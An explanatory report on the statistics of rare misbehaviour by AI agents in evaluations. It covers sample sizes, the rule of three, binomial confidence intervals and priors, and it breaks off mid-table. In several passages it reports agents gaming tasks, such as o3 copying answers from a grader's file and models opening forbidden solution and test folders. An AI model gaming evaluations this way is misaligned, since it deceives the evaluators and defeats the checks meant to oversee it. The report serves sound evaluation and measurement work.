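# Sample sizes, confidence intervals and zero-count bounds for rare misbehavior by AI agents

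## What a gaming rate measures

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command or edits a file on a computer, looks at the result and picks its next step, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by setting them tasks, such as repairing a bug in a software library, and scoring the results with a program. Sometimes an agent scores well in a way the task's designers did not intend, for instance by altering the tests. This is called specification gaming, or gaming for short. Many researchers call it reward hacking, and government evaluators mostly call it cheating. Evaluators now publish gaming rates for models much as they publish success rates. Many of these rates are a few percent or lower, and many are based on fewer than a hundred attempts, which is too few to estimate such a small rate precisely.

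*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical case. An agent running OpenAI's model o3 had to extract the identifiers of certain entries from a 50-megabyte service log and write them to a file. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls to parse the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write the file. Instead, o3 listed the task folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. The scoring program passed the answer because it was correct, but a separate rule that flags any read of the grader's folder detected the shortcut.

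An agent that opens a file its instructions never mentioned can still be gaming the task. Under the definition that Hamin and Edelman gave in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built. The background page to their work, NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not on what the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead covers actions that are out of scope for the task or that the rules explicitly disallow. Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reports runs in which an agent wrote code to read an answer file that did not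 exist. METR counted these runs but says that one could argue otherwise.

### Tasks, runs, incidents and detectors

A task is one problem with its environment and scoring rule. A run is one complete attempt at a task by an agent, which may attempt the same task many times. An incident is a run in which gaming occurred, under a stated definition of gaming. The detector labels a run as gaming or not, and can be a fixed rule, another model or a human reviewer.

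A gaming rate depends on how gaming is defined. Some evaluators count every attempt and others count only the attempts that worked, so their rates measure different quantities. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, CAISI found that all fourteen models it examined had tried to guess the string on at least one puzzle, and some had done so in most of their runs. None of the guesses succeeded. In four runs, or 0.3% of the logs, a model cheated successfully by looking up the answer online.

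The detector shapes the count too. Some evaluators install a rule that fires whenever the agent opens a forbidden file. Others have a model read the transcript and give it a score, and then somebody has to choose a cut-off. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a panel of three reviewer models that rate their confidence from 1 to 10; CAISI reported the runs with an average of 5 or more. The judge in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score near 0.3 marks a first suspicious step, such as probing the scoring program, and 0.85 or above marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. Moving the cut-off from one value to the other changes the number of incidents while the agent's behavior stays exactly the same. (Detectors also make mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

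### A rate belongs to a whole setup

The true rate is the long-run share of runs with an incident, for a fixed model, setup and population of tasks. There is strong evidence against the common practice of speaking of "the model's" gaming rate without specifying the setup and tasks.

The gaming rate depends on the prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests inside each of 89 programming tasks and monitored any access to those files. With the ordinary prompt, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol opened them in 30 of 87 completed runs (34%). With a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, it did so in 14 of 88, and when told not to access solution or test files, in 0 of 89. The model, tools and tasks were the same under all three prompts. The same instruction can also affect models differently. When the prompt named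 the folder and forbade reading it, Google's gemini-3.1-pro still went into it in 14 of 86 runs, while gpt-5.6-sol did so in none of 88.

Changing the tasks can move the rate even further. The same three researchers ran four models on two other gaming benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only gaming can pass them, the models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, a different set of programming problems, no model gamed more than 2%. METR saw a similar gap in ordinary capability tests, where o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on one suite of software tasks and about 30% on another. METR suggested that o3 gamed the second suite more because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

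That surrounding software is the agent's harness, which passes commands to the computer and manages what the model remembers. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, argue that an evaluation always tests the model and harness together. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) supports this with success scores. The ranking of several coding agents reversed when the researchers swapped the model inside them, and they conclude that an evaluation should name the model and harness it tested. Evaluations should also state which files the agent could access, because Thaman cut the average gaming rate of 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the grader's files, checking intermediate steps and making similar repairs to the environment.

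So "this model games 2% of the time" has no definite meaning unless the prompt, harness, tasks and detector are specified. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. People usually want to know the second, which is more uncertain because the score depends on which questions were drawn. The true rate defined above refers to this wider universe whenever the population of tasks is larger than the benchmark.

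### The unit of counting

Two evaluators can agree on all of this and still publish different numbers from the same transcripts, because they divide the transcripts differently. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play text games such as Wordle on a computer that also held planted shortcuts, for example a file with the secret word. A game is one episode, ending in a win, a loss or the turn limit. A trajectory is one or more consecutive games in which the agent keeps its full memory of the earlier ones. Their hack rate is the share of trajectories with gaming in at least one game:

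For a trajectory of N games, H is 1 if any game contains a hack and 0 otherwise. The hack rate is the average of H over trajectories.

The main comparison of models used three-game trajectories (N = 3). If an agent games 10% of its games, and each game is independent, a trajectory stays clean with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the hack rate is 27%. If the agent instead games either all three games of a trajectory or none, the hack rate is 10%, even though the per-game rate is the same. Real agents probably fall in between. In a separate experiment with ten-game trajectories, models often needed several games to discover the shortcut, and once they had used it they almost always used it again. The researchers chose the trajectory as their unit because gaming often appears only after the agent has some experience. That choice is reasonable, but the resulting hack rate isn't comparable to a per-game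 rate.

A study can also count episodes of gaming within each run. *BenchShield* (2026) reports gaming in 314 of 456 agent trajectories, a rate of 69%. Those 314 trajectories contained 419 episodes, since 80 of them had more than one. Dividing episodes by all 456 trajectories gives 0.92, which could be mistaken for a much higher gaming rate, though it describes the same behavior. When the run is the unit, each run counts once, however often the agent games within it.

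### The binomial model

Once the unit and the definition are fixed, the result of an evaluation is k incidents in n runs. The observed rate, k/n, can differ from the true rate p by chance alone, so we need to know how large that difference can be.

The standard answer uses the binomial model, which needs two assumptions. The runs must be independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing further about the outcome of another. And every run must have the same probability p of an incident. The probability of exactly k incidents is then

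P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are the incidents.

If an agent's true gaming rate is 1%, each run is clean with probability 0.99. **The probability that all 100 runs of an evaluation are clean is 0.99^100 = 0.366, or about 37%.** The formula gives 37% for exactly one incident, 18% for two and 8% for three or more. Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent in the same way and publish 0% and 2% without either making an error.

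*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes these assumptions as the common ones for benchmarks and warns that they fail when questions come in related groups. Tasks differ in how easily an agent can game them. The assumptions still hold if every run uses a new task drawn at random from the population, because each run then has the same overall chance of an incident before its task is drawn. They fail when the agent attempts the same few tasks repeatedly. METR found one task that o3 eventually gamed in every run, so a second run of that task added almost no information to the first.

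### What a confidence interval guarantees

A confidence interval gives a range of estimates for the true rate, calculated from the count. The confidence level describes the procedure that produces the interval. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains that if researchers sample the same population many times and compute a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals will contain the true value.

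Suppose an evaluator sees 2 incidents in 100 runs. The exact binomial method gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0.24% to 7.0%. The upper end is the true rate at which 100 runs would produce 2 or fewer incidents only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which they would produce 2 or more only 2.5% of the time. The result is compatible with a true rate about one eighth of the observed 2% or more than three times as high.

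The 95% describes the procedure before the data come in. The theory does not give a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 0.24% and 7.0%, and *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* treats the belief that it does as the basic error on the subject. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies that test how well people understand these ideas, found a version of this error even among the answers that researchers had marked as correct.

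For example, the developer of an agent may already know, from millions of logged runs in the same setup, that the true rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 100 runs produce 2 or more incidents about once in 200 evaluations. A developer who gets this result has no reason to become 95% sure that the rate is above 0.24%, because the logs show that the sample was unlucky. A range that holds the true rate with 95% probability is called a credible interval, and calculating one requires a prior, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand.

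*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that a confidence interval's guarantee holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation hold. An interval computed for independent runs is therefore too narrow when the runs tend to repeat one another. The interval also doesn't forecast the next observed rate. Under ideal conditions, with two equally precise studies and normally distributed estimates, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time.

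The usual worry about rare misbehavior is that the rate might be high, so a one-sided upper bound is a good fit. It puts the whole 5% of permitted error on the high side and sets no lower limit. For 2 incidents in 100 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 6.2%. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 7.0%, equivalent to a one-sided 97.5% bound. A reader who compares a one-sided figure for one model with a two-sided figure for another will see an improvement that comes only from the difference in method. In this report, "upper bound" without a qualifier means a one-sided 95% bound.

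### Why samples are small

More runs would narrow all these ranges, but cost is one obstacle. *EarlyEval* (2026) collected the recorded costs of running three leading models through well-known programming benchmarks. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a comparatively cheap benchmark, cost several hundred dollars, and one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Thaman gives cost as the reason for small samples. Good tasks are also expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and note that specialized benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples.

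Then someone has to check the transcripts. CAISI judged it infeasible to read all its transcripts by hand, so it built the panel of reviewer models. AISI manually reviews transcripts for the capability results it publishes, and says the extra verification delays those results. Reading them can be slow even for experts, because in METR's experience some cases require familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code.

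A study can include many runs in total but few for each rate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* comprises 2,225 runs, which cost about $2,500. They cover five models under five prompts, so each of the 25 rates is based on at most 89 runs, one for each task.

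## What zero observed incidents rule out

One of those 25 rates was zero. When the prompt told gpt-5.6-sol not to access solution or test files, the agent opened none of them in 89 runs, each on a different task. The true rate could still be above zero, since an agent that games one run in 200 would have no incidents in 89 runs about 64% of the time. The standard textbook formula for a confidence interval doesn't work here because it calculates the interval's width from the observed rate, and a rate of zero gives a width of zero. The exact binomial method still works, and with zero incidents it reduces to a few lines of algebra.

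### Deriving the bound

Suppose the true rate is p and the runs are independent. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the n-th root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

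upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 89 runs produce no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the true incident rate is 3.3%, because 0.05^(1/89) is 0.967. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty 89-run evaluations would show no incidents.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it needs no calculator. For 89 runs it gives 3.4%, and its result is always slightly above the exact bound.

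James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. T. A. Louis had published on the same problem in 1981. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

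| Clean runs (n) | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.37% |

The approximation is poor at 10 runs and good enough for most purposes from about 30. The last column comes from replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the derivation. Since ln(0.025) is −3.689, the two-sided version of the rule is about 3.7/n. When no incidents are observed, the lower end of a two-sided interval is always zero. No true rate can be below zero, so the 2.5% of error reserved for the low side goes unused.

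The n in these formulas has to be a count of independent runs, which isn't always easy to find in a published evaluation. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest gaming rate of 13 models, at 0%. Thaman gave each model 40 single tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks. If each of these counts as one run, the upper bound is 3.9%, and the 40 single tasks alone give 7.2%. But the paper also reports a rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, and one incident in 75 runs would be 1.3%, so the published percentages must use a different denominator or weighting. Counting each step of a chain separately would lower the bound, but it would treat dependent steps as independent. The bound also covers only the tasks in the sample. Thaman found that models with near-zero rates on the standard tasks gamed more often on harder variants.

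### How many clean runs a claim needs

An evaluator who wants to claim that the true rate is below some value can solve the same equation for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Showing with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without an incident, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. For a bound below 0.1%, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) give 2,995 in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*. They derived the figure for auditors measuring how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags human authors, but the calculation is the same. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many runs. These numbers are minimums, because after even one incident the evaluator needs more runs to support the same claim.

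Mandap and colleagues attach two conditions that are easy to break in practice. The runs must be independent, which repeated runs of the same task usually are not, and the evaluator must fix the number of runs before seeing any results. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and an evaluator dismisses each incident as a fluke and restarts the count from zero. The evaluator will eventually see 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average, and report a false upper bound just below 1%. An evaluator who keeps going until this happens will always make the false claim, whereas one who fixes the number at 299 in advance will make it 5% of the time.

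### Bayesian answers

The zero-count bound doesn't give the probability that the true rate is low. For that we need a prior, and one that Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the 18th century is still common. Laplace treated every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand, which is now called a uniform prior. After k incidents in n runs, the probability of an incident in the next run is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

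The rule of succession estimates the incident rate as if the evaluator had seen one extra incident and one extra clean run. For 0 incidents in 89 runs, the estimate is 1/91, or 1.1%.

The uniform prior also gives an upper bound. After n clean runs, the probability that the true rate exceeds some value U is (1 − U)^(n + 1). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the earlier exact bound with one more clean run. The rule of three becomes 3/(n + 1). For 89 clean runs, the exact bound is 3.31% and the Bayesian bound is 3.27%. Both round to 3.3%, but only the Bayesian calculation, with its uniform prior, supports the statement that the true rate is below 3.3% with 95% probability.

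Other priors that are supposed to represent ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on rates near 0 and near 1. A clean record removes the weight near 1 but leaves the weight near 0, so the upper bound falls to about 1.9/n, or 2.1% for 89 runs. Priors with even more weight at the two ends can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no analysis of a clean record is objective when the standard "noninformative" priors disagree this much. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, defend the uniform prior as the best choice, and show that among the common priors only it and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. Their preference seems right for rare misbehavior, because the Jeffreys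 prior has infinite density at a rate of zero and so gives extra weight to the reassuring answer before any run has taken place. But the uniform prior isn't neutral either. R. A. Fisher objected in 1956 that a prior that is uniform on one scale, such as the rate itself, is not uniform on another, such as its logarithm.

### Whether to use a strong prior

Winkler and colleagues want analysts to stop looking for a neutral prior and use what they already know. Any symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most medical side effects. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with the old agent's rate, 0.15%,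 as its mean and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, their upper bound is 0.11%, about one sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

Most of that gap comes from the prior. They fitted a curve from a standard family, the beta distributions, to the two numbers. The fitted curve puts about two thirds of its probability on a risk below one in a million, before anyone has received the new agent. An analyst could believe both numbers and still be surprised by this implication. They also show that the upper bound stays below 0.4% for a wide range of prior strengths, but every prior in that comparison has the old agent's rate as its mean, so a reader who doubts that the old agent is a guide to the new one has no reason to accept any of them.

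More algebra won't settle this underlying disagreement. Laplace knew that the rule of succession applies only when you know nothing beyond the observed counts. After using it to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands why it rises.

Prior knowledge about AI agents doesn't always lower the estimated rate. A rate above 50% is not absurd for gaming, since the models on ImpossibleBench gamed at least 78% of the tasks. And gpt-5.6-sol, which had the clean record under the explicit prohibition, gamed 14 of 88 runs (16%) when the prompt gave only a general warning. If an evaluator gives that 16% the weight of ten runs, the expected rate after 89 clean runs is 1.6%, higher than the 1.1% from the rule of succession. Another evaluator could say that an explicit prohibition makes the situation too different for the 16% to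 be relevant. Neither position is unreasonable, so an evaluator who uses a strong prior should also publish the result under a uniform prior, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance came from the runs.

### False certification in existing prompt suites

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur applied the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Many red-team evaluations use a fixed suite of prompts and report how many answers were harmful. Kaur calculates the false-certification probability, the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers produces none in the whole suite. The formula is again (1 − p)^n, but here p is assumed and the probability is calculated.

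A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts has a 73.1% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench, which has 520. On the largest of the eight suites compared, with 2,100 prompts, the chance is still 12.2%. If the model's true rate is 1%, its chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench falls to 0.5%. Keeping that chance below 5% at a 1% rate takes 299 prompts, which seven of the eight suites have. Kaur assumed these harm rates and treated the prompts as roughly independent, so at a given rate the figures depend only on the number of prompts. In an agent evaluation with 89 runs, an agent that games 1% of the time has a 41% chance of never being observed doing so.

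A false-certification probability of 59.4% means that a model with the assumed failure rate has a 59.4% chance of producing a clean record on AdvBench. Calculating the chance that a model with a clean record is unsafe also requires a prior over failure rates.

### Clean records as evidence

Kaur handles this last step with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the true rate is p and that it is half of p, since a 50% reduction is, according to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a clean record the ratio is

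[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For AdvBench and a rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds between 0.1% and 0.05% would lower their probability for the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to 44%. For a rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and someone who began with even odds between 1% and 0.5% would lower it from 50% to 7%.

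Kaur uses these ratios against critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a failure is common, a few hundred clean runs are strong evidence against it. If it is rare, a clean record was likely all along and shows very little. The number of clean runs needed depends on the rate in question and on how much evidence the evaluator wants:

| What the clean record achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
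|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of p against p/2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the evaluator should require a hundredfold reduction in the odds that it is unsafe. With a practical limit of 100,000 prompts, seeing no incidents cannot halve those odds if an unsafe model would misbehave on less than about 0.0014% of prompts.

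How strongly a clean record counts against a failure rate of p depends on the alternative hypothesis. A rate of p is hard to tell apart from p/2 because both often produce clean records. If the alternative is that the model never fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − p)^n, the false-certification probability, and the same strength of evidence requires about half as many runs as when the alternative is p/2.

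Kaur also compares a clean record with a single failure. One harmful answer in n prompts has a likelihood ratio of 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1), which is 1.54 for AdvBench at a rate of 0.1%. This is stronger evidence than the clean record's 0.77 and points in the opposite direction. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.69/n, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and would be 0.78% for 89 agent runs. Above that rate, the clean record is stronger evidence, and at 1%, according to Kaur, it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure.

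I would not lean on that last comparison, some evaluators may be tempted to say, and they would be right to hesitate.

At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, and at 0.5% between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favors the lower rate, as a clean record does. The two results favor different rates only when p is below about 0.27%, as Kaur acknowledges. A single failure is therefore evidence for the higher rate, but outweighed by a clean record, only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%. A confirmed failure also shows that the model is capable of the behavior, a question no clean record can settle.

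Besides adding runs, testers can get more evidence by using a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of models with the dangerous behavior and 10% of models without it. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model has the behavior by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations. To measure the 90%, testers would have to run the campaign on a model known to have the behavior, and Kaur says that laboratories almost never publish such a figure.

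### Misreading 3/n and 0.0%

The upper bound is not an estimate of the true rate. If one agent has no incidents in 20 runs and another has none in 300, their upper bounds are 13.9% and 1.0%, but the difference comes entirely from the number of runs and is not evidence that the first agent games more.

Using the upper bound as an estimate can even make a danger look smaller. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, discuss a screening test for a disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. After about 13,000 correct negative results, one author's daughter became the first baby to test positive. The higher the test's false-positive rate, the less likely she was to have the disorder. The observed rate of zero would make the disorder certain, while the upper bound of 3/13,000 gives a 1.8% chance. Smith, Winkler and Fryback argue for using the average rate under a prior informed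 by medical experts, 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3% chance.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a single best guess of the event rate after n trials with no events, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. This gives 0.45% for 89 clean runs. The rule of succession gives more than twice as much, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Such estimates are also a bad basis for comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis, where 1% of deaths had been avoidable, and then sees no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they interpret as a reduction in risk. But if nothing had changed, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths in 50 patients.

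Three is also not a safe upper limit on the number of incidents in a second evaluation of the same size. The rule of three limits the average number over many such evaluations, and a single evaluation can exceed that average. Tuyl and colleagues calculate between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence for a limit of 3, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for this purpose.

Finally, a reported rate of 0% may be the result of rounding. One incident in just over 200 runs, or four in 1,000, is 0% to the nearest whole percent. Four incidents in 1,000 runs have an upper bound of 0.9%, three times the bound for zero incidents in the same number of runs. The four successful cheats that CAISI found on Cybench, 0.3% of the logs, would also round to 0%. With one decimal place, one incident in more than 2,000 runs rounds to 0.0%. Kaur's table of false-certification probabilities has entries of 0.0% that are small positive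 numbers. Publishing the counts of incidents and runs avoids this problem, but Kaur found only one harm rate with both counts in nine public disclosures about frontier models.

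## Intervals when a few incidents are observed

Most introductory statistics courses teach one confidence interval for a percentage, and many AI evaluations use it. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. The standard error estimates how much the observed rate would vary from one evaluation to the next:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n.

The 95% Wald interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 1 incident in 100 runs, the standard error is 0.995 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%. The lower end is impossible because a gaming rate can't be negative. The upper end is more misleading because it looks plausible but is too low. If the true rate were 4%, about 9% of 100-run evaluations would produce one incident or none, so a single incident doesn't rule out 4%.

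Adding runs doesn't fix the negative lower end, which occurs after one, two or three incidents in any evaluation with at least 14 runs. After zero incidents the interval has no width, so the zero-count bound needed a different method.

### Why the number of incidents matters

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve with 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. By the central limit theorem, the observed rate is approximately normal when there are enough independent runs, but the number needed depends on the true rate. If an evaluation produces one incident on average, the count can fall only one below the average but can rise several above it, so its distribution is lopsided. The distribution is almost exactly the same for 100 runs at a true rate of 1% as for 10,000 runs at a true rate of 0.01%, so the larger evaluation is no closer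 to normal.

A second problem is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. If an evaluator happens to see fewer incidents than the true rate would predict, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow.

The usual measure of an interval is its coverage, the share of repeated evaluations in which it contains the true rate. With a true rate of 1% and 100 runs, the 95% Wald interval has a coverage of only 63%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate come from evaluations with no incidents, which happen 37% of the time and give an interval from 0% to 0%.

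The Wald interval's coverage doesn't improve steadily as runs accumulate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 runs and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from the 15% of evaluations with exactly one incident. The upper end of their interval is 0.5006% with 591 runs but 0.4997% with 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate.

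Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected number of incidents, n × p, is at least 5. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition without knowing p, and that coverage can be as low as about 87% even when it holds. With a threshold of 10, coverage can still fall to 93% or below.

### Three better intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, is the exact binomial method from the earlier sections, with 2.5% of permitted error on each side. For 1 incident in 100 runs, the upper end solves

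(1 − p)^100 + 100 × p × (1 − p)^99 = 0.025,

which gives 5.4%. The lower end solves 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, which gives 0.03%.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error differently. For every candidate true rate p, it uses the standard error that evaluations would have if p were correct, √(p(1 − p)/n), and it keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Take a candidate rate of 5%. The observed 1% is four percentage points away, which is about four Wald standard errors. But if the true rate were 5%, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the observed rate would be only 1.8 standard errors away. So 5% stays in the interval. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for p gives both ends:

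(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For 1 in 100 this is (2.92 ± 2.74) / 103.84, or 0.2% to 5.4%.

The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of the Bayesian posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior. Its ends are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, which most statistical software can calculate. For 1 incident in 100, the interval is 0.1% to 4.6%.

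The table compares the methods for 100 runs. The last column is the coverage of each method when the true rate is 1%.

| Method | 0 incidents | 1 incident | 2 incidents | 3 incidents | 5 incidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% | −0.7% to 4.7% | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0.7% to 9.3% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 92% |
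| Jeffreys | 0% to 2.5% | 0.1% to 4.6% | 0.4% to 6.3% | 0.9% to 7.8% | 1.9% to 10.6% | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.6% to 11.3% | 98% |

### Why exact intervals are too wide

Clopper-Pearson guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, but its coverage is usually higher. Incidents come in whole numbers, so the error rate can't be set to exactly 5%. With a true rate of 1% and 100 runs, the interval misses the true rate only after four or more incidents, which happens 1.8% of the time. If it also missed after three, the error rate would be 7.9%. In this example, the 2.5% error allowed for intervals entirely below the true rate also goes unused, because the interval's upper end is 3.6% even after zero incidents.

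Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on its coverage guarantee. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. It is close to the interval Clopper-Pearson would give if only half the probability of the observed result were counted in each tail.

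For more than 40 runs, Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two incidents and two clean runs to the data and then applies the Wald formula. They recommend it because it is easy to remember, which isn't a good enough reason to use it for rare incidents. For 1 incident in 100 runs it gives −0.3% to 6.1%, so its lower end is negative, like the Wald interval's. In a comment published with the article, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull prefer the Wilson interval for statistical practice and their own for elementary teaching.

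The Wilson interval also has a weakness near zero, but it is fairly harmless for this purpose. In the table, the interval misses a true rate of 1% after three incidents because its lower end is 1.03%. Its coverage near zero is lowest, at 84%, when the true rate is about 0.18/n, because a single incident then puts the lower end above the true rate. In both cases the interval makes the agent look worse than it is. The upper ends, which matter more to someone worried about gaming, are almost the same as Clopper-Pearson's.

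When no incidents are observed, the upper end of the Jeffreys interval is too low. For 100 runs without an incident it is 2.5%, against 3.6% for the exact method. Brown and colleagues propose a modified version that substitutes the exact figure. An evaluator who expects to see no incidents should use that version or another method.

### A shortcut for upper bounds

The Wilson formula is less reliable for the one-sided upper bounds that this report uses. Replacing 1.96 with 1.645, the one-sided value, gives a bound of 2.6% after 100 runs without an incident, while the exact bound is 3.0%. If the true rate were just above 2.6%, 6.9% of 100-run evaluations would have no incidents and produce a bound below the true rate, which is more than the permitted 5%. The exact method is a better choice for one-sided bounds, and it has a simple approximation.

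When the true rate is small and there are many runs, the number of incidents approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count λ = n × p. The probability of k incidents is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. After one incident, the upper bound on λ is the value at which one or fewer incidents would occur 5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05.

The solution is λ = 4.74, so the upper bound on the true rate is 4.74/n. This extends the rule of three to evaluations with incidents:

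| Incidents | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
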